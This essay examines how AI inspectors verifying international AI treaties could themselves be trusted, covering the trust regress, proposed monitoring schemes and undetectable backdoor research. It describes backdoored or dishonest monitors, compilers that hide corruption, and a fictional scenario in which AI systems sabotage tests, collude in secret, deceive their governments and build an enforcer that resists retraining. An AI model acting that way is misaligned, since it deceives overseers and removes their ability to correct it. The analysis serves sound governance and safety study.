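# Who Verifies the Monitors When AI Systems Police AI Developers

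## The problem of verifying the monitor

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. States have long used it in arms control, and several research groups now propose using it for artificial intelligence (AI), so that rival states or companies could accept limits on AI development and check one another. Under some of these proposals, AI systems would do part of the checking. These systems are themselves products of AI development, and someone has to confirm that their reports are true.

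Suppose two rival states agree to ban training runs above a certain size. Training is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. The states still permit inference, which is using the finished model to answer questions or do work. Each state keeps records of what its data centres have computed. An AI model that both states have approved checks the records and outputs "no violation".

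Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed limits like those in this example. Their agreement would cap the size of AI training runs, with the United States and China leading the coalition. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Somebody has to read the records because the hardware alone gives little evidence of whether a state is keeping a promise to do only inference. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification.

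*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state under inspection the prover and the state that wants assurance the verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state is both. A monitor is any person, device or AI system that reports whether the prover is keeping the rules. An AI inspector is an AI model that does this by reading evidence and returning a verdict.

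### Why not send people?

Human inspectors did this work in the Cold War and were central to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues expect them to matter for AI too, mainly for confirming that buildings and hardware match what the prover has declared. But millions of specialised AI chips already exist, and inspecting all of them often and in detail would be infeasible.

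Digital evidence is even harder to inspect. Training datasets and large models range from gigabytes to petabytes, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than a million years to finish a petabyte of plain text. An inspector could use software to analyze it, but the verdict would then depend on the software, and Harack and colleagues question whether the person would add anything to what the tools already show. New work also keeps arriving during the inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that checks built into hardware have the advantage of not depending on an auditor's capacity to oversee ever larger and more numerous uses of AI.

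Human assessors also remember any of a rival's secrets they see, whereas a technician can wipe a computer after it has examined them. Harack and colleagues consider remedies as severe as housing assessors in isolated facilities for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. They still see a use for people in checking small objects, such as the plan for an inference job, and in hearing appeals when an automated check flags something.

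### What the verifier has to take on trust

Suppose the verdict in the example is correct. The verifier still has little reason to rely on it unless all of the following hold.

- The evidence is complete. An honest model reading honest records from nine data centres will report no violation if the banned run took place in a tenth. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore split verification into two jobs: showing that declared computing follows the rules, and showing that no large undeclared computing exists. The undeclared part is hard because it means proving a negative. It helps that chips are countable, since every hour of chip time that declared work accounts for is an hour unavailable for anything else, though secret chip production would spoil the count.
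- The evidence is genuine. A prover could run one job and file the record of another.
- The model is the one both sides agreed on. Whoever hosts it could swap in different weights. MIRI describes a similar worry about safety tests, where a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it actually uses.
- The model is competent and honest. It has to recognise a banned run that somebody has disguised, and then report it. Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could lock a model's dangerous abilities behind a password so that no known test finds them. The same trick would work inside an inspector, as a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger, such as a phrase in the records that makes the model overlook what follows.
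- Its instructions match the rule. If they tell the model to flag any single job above the limit, a prover who splits one large run into a thousand small jobs gets a clean report. The rule itself may also miss its purpose. As Baker and colleagues point out, confirming that a training run stayed under a given number of operations leaves open whether that number addresses the danger that worried the states.
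- Someone will act on the report. Harack and colleagues hold that an agreement needs enforcement as well as verification. In an analysis for War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, and the usefulness of detection depends on how soon it comes.

Even if each of the six conditions had a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be only about 74 percent.

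A monitor can miss a violation, which leaves the compliant state behind a cheating rival, or report one that never happened, which may wreck a treaty that both sides were keeping. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, and where violations are rare, most alarms may be false. A dishonest monitor can make either error deliberately to favour one side, so the prover needs to trust it as much as the verifier does.

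How many missed violations a state can tolerate depends on how much harm one would do. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. States spent decades on verification before they accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet they signed the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol at all, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect states to want a good deal of certainty with AI.

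### The regress

The verifier relies on a monitor because it does not trust the prover's word, but it also needs a reason to trust the monitor. It can test the monitor, but then it has to trust whoever wrote the tests and the computer that ran them. A tester who favoured the prover could have left out exactly the cases that the monitor gets wrong. The verifier can appoint a reviewer for the tests, perhaps another AI model, but it then needs a reason to believe the reviewer's report. This problem is the trust regress, in which each monitor needs another monitor to check it.

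The prover faces the same problem. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that keeps its tests of the prover's models secret so that the prover cannot prepare for them. Such a test could reveal whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so expose a weakness in the prover's military. The prover will want a check on the tests, and then someone must verify that check. Harack and colleagues leave a robust solution outside the scope of their study, but they suggest partial remedies, including giving neutral states wider access to the private code and having many parties build tests separately and compare the results.

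The problem of who monitors the monitor is much older than computers. The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for mechanism design theory, which studies how to write rules that produce a desired outcome even when participants act in their own interest. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), begins with the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards could not be trusted either. Plato's character Glaucon had taken the opposite view, that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

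### Three ways it can end

One possibility is an endless chain of monitors. Hurwicz notes that infinitely many guardians are not usually available, and that guardians who serve several clients may still run out of capacity. In practice the chain ends when money or patience runs out, and everyone trusts the last monitor by default. Cheap AI makes a longer chain affordable, but if the monitors are all copies of the same model, they share the same blind spots, and the tenth will catch very little that the first missed.

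The chain can also form a circle. In Hurwicz's example of three guards and a treasure, the first guard looks after the treasure and checks on the third, who checks on the second, who checks on the first. Elections work in a similar way because officials police the citizens, supervisors police the officials, and the citizens can vote the supervisors out. Hurwicz adds the condition that the watching must produce truthful behaviour. It would fail to do so if the three guards had agreed to share the treasure. A circle therefore needs members who would gain by exposing each other. Rival states have an advantage here, since each would usually be glad to catch the other cheating.

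Alternatively, the chain can stop at a base, something that both sides accept without a further monitor. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by an unauthorised exit. The spikes can't be bribed. A base still needs some checking, because somebody has to install the spikes and see that they still work, but each side can do that checking itself, with its own people and instruments, instead of relying on anyone's report. Hurwicz thought physical devices were perhaps the least important way to enforce rules, but they matter more between states that share no police, courts or voters.

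### What makes a base trustworthy

Computer security has a precise version of this idea. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the US research corporation MITRE, deals with computers that many users share but on which they may not see all of one another's data. The trusted computing base is the whole set of mechanisms that control who may read or change what. "Trusted" here means relied upon. A part belongs to the base if its failure could break the security policy, regardless of how well it was built. If the base works correctly, the policy holds even if the rest of the system is faulty or hostile.

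Nibaldi set three requirements for the base. It must be complete, so that every attempt to reach data passes through it. It must protect itself against tampering. And it must be verifiable, meaning its builders can demonstrate convincingly that it is correct. To help make it verifiable, Nibaldi advised designers to leave out any operation not strictly related to security.

The advice follows from how hard complex systems are to check. A device that takes 16 bits of input has 65,536 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all. A text of only a hundred letters has more than 10^141 possibilities, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. For software too complex to test exhaustively, Nibaldi described a proof in stages: first that the specification upholds the policy, then that the program implements the specification, and finally that the machine code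 implements the program. Every function added to the base adds work at each stage.

Nibaldi also allowed for privileged programs that may break the general policy in certain ways, such as one that declassifies information, and warned that the proof becomes more complex as their duties grow. An AI inspector is an extreme case because it reads the prover's most sensitive records and decides what the verifier will learn from them by applying a rule written in ordinary language. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for studying the inner workings of frontier models inadequate for verifying those workings to another party. If a regime puts such a model in its trusted base, nobody can fully inspect that base.

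Even simple electronics can be contentious between rivals. The blog post *If you can't trust then verify* reports that decades of arms-control talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both could trust. Nibaldi's specification left out personnel and physical security, but a treaty has to cover both. If the other side cannot check the work of the technician who installs the recording device, that technician is also part of the trusted base.

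### Aligned and constrained monitors

There are two reasons to believe a monitor that nobody can fully inspect. It may be aligned, meaning that its aims lead it to report truthfully even when no one could catch it lying. Or it may be constrained, meaning that, whatever its aims, either it cannot gain by lying or others would detect its lies.

Hurwicz drew much the same distinction among human guardians. Some, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed but were rare. Other guardians behave well out of self-interest. In his example, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The sting advanced the officials' careers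 and protected them from blame, so self-interest is enough to explain it, whether or not they were honest.

Hurwicz explains when self-interest suffices by comparing the game that the rules describe with the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal. In the strong sense, enforcement succeeds when each illegal strategy is worse for the player than some legal one. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists sometimes call such equilibria self-enforcing, but Hurwicz objects that this claim considers only legal moves. Designers of monitoring schemes can make the same mistake if they show that honest reporting is everyone's best choice within the protocol but overlook moves outside it, such as replacing the model's weights or bribing the person who installs them.

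It is unclear what career prospects or the fear of prison would mean to an AI model, so constraining one mostly means making its lies detectable, for instance by having people recheck a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose they recheck 5 percent and always recognise a false one. A monitor that lies 60 times then has less than a 5 percent chance of escaping notice, but one that lies once has a 95 percent chance, and a single lie might be enough to hide a banned training run. The people who recheck must also be verified, so constraining the monitor only shifts the problem to them unless the chain of checks ends in something that can be trusted without a further check.

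If the verifier could be sure that a monitor was aligned, it could trust the monitor not to tell a single decisive lie. But an aligned monitor would behave well under observation, and so would a dishonest one that was waiting for the case that mattered. The other state also has to be convinced, and it has most reason to suspect the monitor that its rival built and knows best.

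## Proposals for AI systems that police AI developers

Proposed AI monitors range from a model that helps a human inspector search files, which can do only limited damage by lying, to one that decides whether a country's data centres may run, which could do a great deal.

### A search assistant for human inspectors

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Sceptics object that the tools are years away. States would refuse monitoring that leaked their secrets, and the methods that protect secrets can't yet withstand a determined government, which could extract the keys from a chip or flip its bits with a laser to fool them.

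Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, answer that the American and Chinese governments could send people instead. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They would question staff, examine hardware and have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as the company's head of information security but could not operate anything.

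The argument that this needs no new technology relies on data that companies already collect. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Someone would only have to combine the logs and give the inspectors permission to read them. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their own successors, the inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check what each one is for. They could limit how long AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, may work unattended. They could also measure how much a model improves in post-training, the refinement that follows its main training run, and block the company from deploying a model that has improved too much. To look for undeclared projects, they would compare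 chip makers' sales records with the computing power that companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

AI plays a small part in these inspections. The inspectors "might direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted external AIs" to search the company's data for possible violations, and people would review the results. That review would make it hard for a dishonest agent to invent a violation, but the agent could easily hide one. Suppose it searches ten million messages and returns two hundred. The inspectors can check all two hundred, but they learn nothing about the messages it left out. If the agent is the company's own, the company trained it, runs it, and could replace it overnight.

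An outside AI would avoid that conflict of interest but would need somewhere to run. A Chinese inspector in California would presumably prefer a Chinese model. The model's owner would not want its weights on an American company's computers, and the American company would not want its messages copied to China. The obvious compromise is a computer that both sides trust and neither controls, which is close to the technology the sceptics say is missing.

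Choussat and Khoja could reply that the company may as well let the messages leave its premises. They argue that AI companies leak anyway, because employees change jobs and share breakthroughs on internal chat, and because spies can bribe staff or tamper with hardware before it arrives. If both governments believed this, each could copy the other's logs and search them at home with a model of its choice. That would solve the problem of the company's agents, but only for logs the company had kept honestly. A government that expects to lose some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over the rest, especially where a company does military work.

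Choussat and Khoja also cite the Russian and American inspectors who counted warheads by hand at each other's bases for more than two decades after the Cold War. But inspectors can count warheads without the host's software, whereas no team of people could read a large AI company's records unaided. The claim that a slowdown needs no new technology is therefore convincing for interviews, site visits and checks on the biggest computing jobs, which may be enough to catch a large training run. It is much weaker for violations that show up only in the text of the logs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools still under development for checks such as whether a data centre is serving the model it has declared.

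### Monitors on loan from a rival

Competing laboratories could also monitor one another. Each would do its work with its own AI and use its rivals' models to monitor the activities where a mistake or a crime would be most dangerous. For example, Claude might do Anthropic's research while ChatGPT and Gemini monitored it. This might also help stop a group inside one company from using its AI to seize power, since the group would be less likely to control the rivals' models as well.

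The arrangement needs a server run by a third party. Laboratory A sends the server the code it wants monitored. Laboratory B sends the weights of its monitoring model, with an instruction to help only with detecting catastrophic actions. A then tells B's model to flag any such actions in the code, though the model can't stop them.

Laboratory A does not want laboratory B to see its code, and B does not want A to steal its model or use it for free research under the pretence of monitoring. A would therefore have to prove that it was using B's model only for monitoring, without revealing what its own AI systems were doing. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, could do this in principle. The server would also have to be secure enough for both laboratories to trust it with their most valuable property.

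Even with a perfect server, an outsider would learn little from this arrangement about whether A is obeying a rule. A gives the monitor its instructions and could define a catastrophic action too narrowly. If the alarms go only to A, A can use them to control its own AI systems, but no one else learns of them. A regulator could write the instructions and receive the alarms instead, but the laboratories would then have to trust the regulator, and so would anyone who relied on its reports.

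B's model is attractive as a monitor because B would gain from exposing A. But the same rivalry gives B a reason to build a monitor that raises too many alarms. If A also monitors B, the two companies may prefer to overlook each other's violations, like Hurwicz's three guards agreeing to share the treasure.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of what the team thinks governments should do. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's recommendation of a "verified slowdown", which would spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a year.

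Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Next they trace existing chips, using customer records to find those outside conspicuously large data centres. Then they move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites. Each country sends auditors to the other's whitesites to confirm that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Companies continue training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together, by the same amount.

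The chip count would not be perfect. The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In the account on Astral Codex Ten, this becomes an assurance that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be in whitesites. But the supplement's figure is a share of the world's computing power, not China's. If China owned a fifth of the world total, 1.4 percent of that total would be 7 percent of China's share. The plan allows for some cheating because, by its calculations, a project hidden in the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage.

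Inside the whitesites, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the working AI systems do. At this stage of the story, their only role is to flag anything suspicious to human monitors. People also constantly test the security, with help from AI models that act as a rogue system. These measures are mainly meant to stop the working AI systems from escaping or sabotaging their research. They would also constrain developers, because by the mid-2030s of the story AI systems as capable as the best human experts do much of the research, and a company that wanted to break the rules would have to give the forbidden work to systems under foreign observation.

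Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few decisions, including the use of nuclear weapons. Politicians still make policy, but an AI could refuse an unjustified order to launch nuclear missiles. The systems get this power to block decisions only after about ten years of work on whether they can be trusted.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly all use of AI as plain text, through optical taps on the cables. In an economy that runs on AI, whoever controlled the taps could watch almost everything. The plan would let some AI services keep no record of their customers' requests, up to a worldwide cap equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A second tier, equal to 100 million H100s, would offer that privacy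 only some of the time, and a third, equal to 100 billion, would offer none.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. If they hadn't agreed, the plan's last resort would have been that each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own. A monitoring AI can't report a violation until somebody has decided what counts as one.

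One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought that transparency combined with the threat of mutual destruction would already improve on the present situation, and said the team would gladly adopt a better governance design if someone produced one. The author also thought that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private, and that most alternatives would make surveillance worse. Another participant in the discussion was not persuaded and argued that governments powerful enough to carry out the plan would always do better for themselves by dropping the privacy protections.

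### Is Plan A "trustless"?

The deal is supposed to be trustless, which Astral Codex Ten explains as meaning that it is impossible to cheat and worth having even if the other side tries its hardest to break it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification could never be trustless. The parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying activities, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

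Alexander and Friedman disagree partly because they use the word "trust" differently. For Alexander, it means believing in the other country's good intentions, which neither country has to do. Friedman's list covers the parts of the system that have to work, which Nibaldi calls the trusted base. A country could shorten the list by checking some items itself, since its engineers can examine the monitoring hardware and its spies can test the declarations. But engineers can't establish that a classification rule is fair or that a tribunal will apply it honestly. Friedman is right that those items would have to be trusted, and an AI monitor would depend on all of them.

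Friedman's larger complaint is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change. War on the Rocks similarly argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Algorism, a more sympathetic critic, calls Plan A the best published blueprint and thinks its weakest point is conduct rather than technology. Friedman notes that the plan's individual authors put the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 percent, and that their analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

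### An enforcer that both sides build

The most powerful monitor in these proposals would enforce a treaty by itself. Part of its appeal is speed. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considers the prediction that AI systems designing their own successors could transform the world too quickly for people to deliberate or supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow this down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, and some cited the failures of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examines how the case of intelligent software differs from that of nuclear weapons. One difference is that an AI, unlike a warhead, might be able to inspect others of its kind, and at their speed.

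*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, describes such an enforcer in detail. It appears in the more hopeful ending, in which the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer. By June 2028, the United States has a superintelligent model called Safer-4 and China has one called DeepCent-2. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse.

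The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, for China to run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security at those data centres. The talks stall. Lie detectors for the human negotiators would have the same problem, because China would not trust American ones and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the Chinese ones. The story illustrates the trust regress, since every test that might settle the question relies on something that one side has reason to doubt.

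In July the two AI systems negotiate directly. DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4, in deniable terms, that it does not care about China at all. They divide the resources of space according to each side's strength, then write a second treaty for the public. To enforce both, they agree to design a new AI, called Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to uphold the treaty regardless of any later orders or retraining. They also plan chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. The countries do not need to find every old chip, because once most chips in both run the new AI, either government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other.

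The public treaty keeps the peace. Safer-4 has told the White House about the secret bargain, but DeepCent-2 has told China only about the public treaty. Around 2030, AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls.

A joint design protects both sides only while the two designers remain rivals. Here the designers have made their own deal, and the people they represent can't follow the work well enough to notice. Checking Consensus-1 more carefully would not have helped China if DeepCent-2 did the checking. An enforcer that resists retraining also keeps its designers' mistakes, so neither government could correct it if it misread the treaty.

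Even perfect enforcement would not settle what the treaty should contain. Each side might hold out for a larger share of the benefits, and an AI that could bind itself irrevocably might gain by being the first to announce that it would reject any deal that didn't give it almost everything.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story is a forecast, not a recommendation. In Plan A, which comes largely from the same team, AI systems do not receive comparable powers for about a decade. The jointly designed chips are also a serious obstacle, since Washington and Moscow never agreed on one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies on copying network traffic and does not need mutually trusted chips.

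### A treaty built on chip counts and people

MIRI's draft agreement gives most of this work to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations.

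MIRI's draft would enforce these limits by controlling chips. It would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Separate articles cover gathering chips into monitored sites, monitoring the factories that make them and verifying how their owners use them. States would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later take over some of the inspectors' work.

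The United States and China would each also run their own checks, so an official in either country who doubted an inspector's report could ask their own intelligence agency. This is an important advantage over any shared AI monitor, because neither government has to trust a system that the other may have corrupted.

But a fixed limit on chips would become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To stay equally strict, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. It relies on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the necessary skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and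 intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also confirm that the permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest forbidden research.

Inspectors can count chips easily, but a forbidden idea may exist only in someone's notes or a short piece of code, and inspectors have to understand it to recognize that it is forbidden. They can then take the idea home. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that if a laboratory then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it, and each could use it in secret. An AI inspector that retained only its verdict would avoid this problem, which is a good argument for using one if both governments could trust the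 verdict.

### What exists so far

Consensus-1 is fictional, and the proposal for laboratories to lend each other monitors is an outline of a few steps. Whole-lab inspection would use logs and AI agents that companies already have, but the right of a rival state's inspectors to read the logs and direct the agents has only been proposed. The draft agreement has no signatories, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it is missing.

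Plan A is harder to classify because engineers are working on some of its parts. Astral Codex Ten describes the monitoring technology as one to two years from being ready. Friedman is more pessimistic, citing the project's own assessment, which lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Researchers have also built prototype AI inspectors, but at a far smaller scale than monitoring two rival countries' data centres would require.

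| Proposal | What the AI reads | What it outputs | Who owns it | Its powers | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Company messages, work logs, code and chip records | Possible violations for people to review | The inspected company, or an outside party | Flags only; inspectors and governments act | That the logs are complete and the agent leaves nothing out |
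| Monitors on loan from a rival | The monitored laboratory's critical code | Alarms about catastrophic actions | A rival laboratory, on a third party's server | Flags only | The server, the instructions, and the rival's honesty |
| Plan A | Nearly everything that AI systems do in monitored data centres | Reports to human monitors | Other companies and countries | Flags at first; may block a few decisions, such as a nuclear launch, from about 2040 | The chip count, the monitoring hardware, the rules and whoever settles disputes |
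| Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* | Not specified | Enforcement of the treaty | Designed jointly by two rival AI systems | Blocks and punishes, and resists retraining | Both designers, the chips, and the text of the treaty |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | No central role for AI | Findings by inspectors and intelligence agencies | Not applicable | States impose sanctions or disrupt the project | The chip count, the inspectors, and each state's own intelligence |

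## Testing whether the monitoring model can be trusted

Most of these proposals require one party to rely on a model that another party built. Suppose the United States supplies the AI inspector for a treaty with China and hands over the full weights, the software that runs them and an account of the training. Chinese engineers have six months to find out whether the inspector would report an American violation as readily as a Chinese one.

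Testers can find out how well the monitoring model handles the kinds of records they test it on, but finding out whether it contains a hidden exception is much harder. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical examination can detect one.

### A compiler that conceals its own corruption

Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a computer runs. The compiler is a program too, and programmers often compile a new version of it with the old one. Ken Thompson (1984) explained how to exploit this practice in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He planted two pieces of code in a compiler for the Unix operating system. One detected the source code of the login program and compiled it so that it would also accept a password Thompson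 knew. The other detected the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into the new version.

After compiling this once and installing the binary, Thompson could delete both pieces from the source. From then on, clean source code produced a corrupt compiler, which produced corrupt login programs and more corrupt compilers. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

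AI development has a similar loop. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models. A corrupt model doing this work might corrupt its successors, so the Chinese engineers would also have to ask about the earlier models that helped build the inspector.

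David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a remedy for compilers. It starts with a suspect compiler and its published source code. In the simplest case, the compiler is supposed to have compiled itself. The check has three steps.

1. Compile the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting binary will differ from the suspect one, because the two compilers write machine code differently. But it should behave as the source code prescribes.
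2. Use that new binary to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the source code describes the suspect compiler accurately, the two match bit for bit.

The second compiler can itself be malicious, as long as its tricks don't affect this compilation. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the binary, so somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is acceptable.

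### Why nobody can compile a model twice

China would have difficulty checking the inspector by retraining it with its own tools and comparing the weights. One obstacle is that Wheeler's method needs a compiler that gives the same output every time. Training spreads its arithmetic over many chips, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding, so two runs can produce different weights. Engineers can suppress much of this variation by using the same software, hardware and random numbers in both runs, but then China would be repeating the American process with American tools.

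Using independent tools to check a network is a deeper problem. Two compilers that haven't been tampered with should produce programs that behave alike, because the definition of the programming language specifies what a program should do, but nothing comparable specifies what a network should do after training on a given text dataset. A Chinese team that used the same data with different software and a different random starting point would get a different network, and could not infer anything about tampering from the difference.

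Even a perfect match would prove less for a model than for a compiler, because a competent reader can work out what a program will do from its source code, but no one can work out how a model will behave by reading its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A reader who sampled the data at random would probably never see one of those documents.

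Wheeler's method still works on the ordinary software around the model. A poisoned build system can insert a backdoor when it converts a clean model into a runnable program. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends repeatable builds and double-compiling to defend against this. Both are worth doing because they leave fewer places to hide a backdoor, but they can't show whether the weights themselves contain one.

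### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to charge applicants for telling them which few digits of their application to change so that the model approves it. If the bank tests the model for accuracy, the model will do well.

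An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, which labels every input +1 or −1. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite label, *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish classifiers made by the dishonest procedure from honest ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the definition covers every practical test, including those not yet invented.

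An examiner's ability to find a backdoor depends heavily on how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and read the answers. A malicious trainer can then put an undetectable backdoor into any model by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model gives the wrong answer only when the input carries a valid signature, so an examiner without the key would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. Even an examiner who has seen several doctored inputs can't make another. This holds as long as secure signatures exist, an assumption that much of computer security already relies on.

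With white-box access, the examiner also sees the weights and might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for this case only for simple networks that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. An examiner who inspects the weights, the data and even those random numbers still can't detect the backdoor without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. In one version, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the other, it is finding a planted pattern in random data.

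*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks. Their first layer is fixed and random and compresses *n* numbers into *m*, and their later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer knows a secret change *z* that can be added to any input while barely affecting the output. A monitoring model with this flaw might give a banned training run almost the same score as a harmless job.

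No test, even with unlimited computing power, can tell the honest and backdoored versions apart with an advantage greater than roughly √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compresses a million numbers into a hundred, that is about 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because honest networks of this kind contain such blind spots too. Nobody can find them efficiently, but a dishonest trainer knows one from the start. Since the main difference is what the trainer knows, studying the weights more closely can't help much.

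None of this proves that a language model trained in the ordinary way could hide a backdoor from someone with its weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models only where honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical. They also point out that the lattice-based construction of 2022 has a weakness, because an outsider without the key could efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

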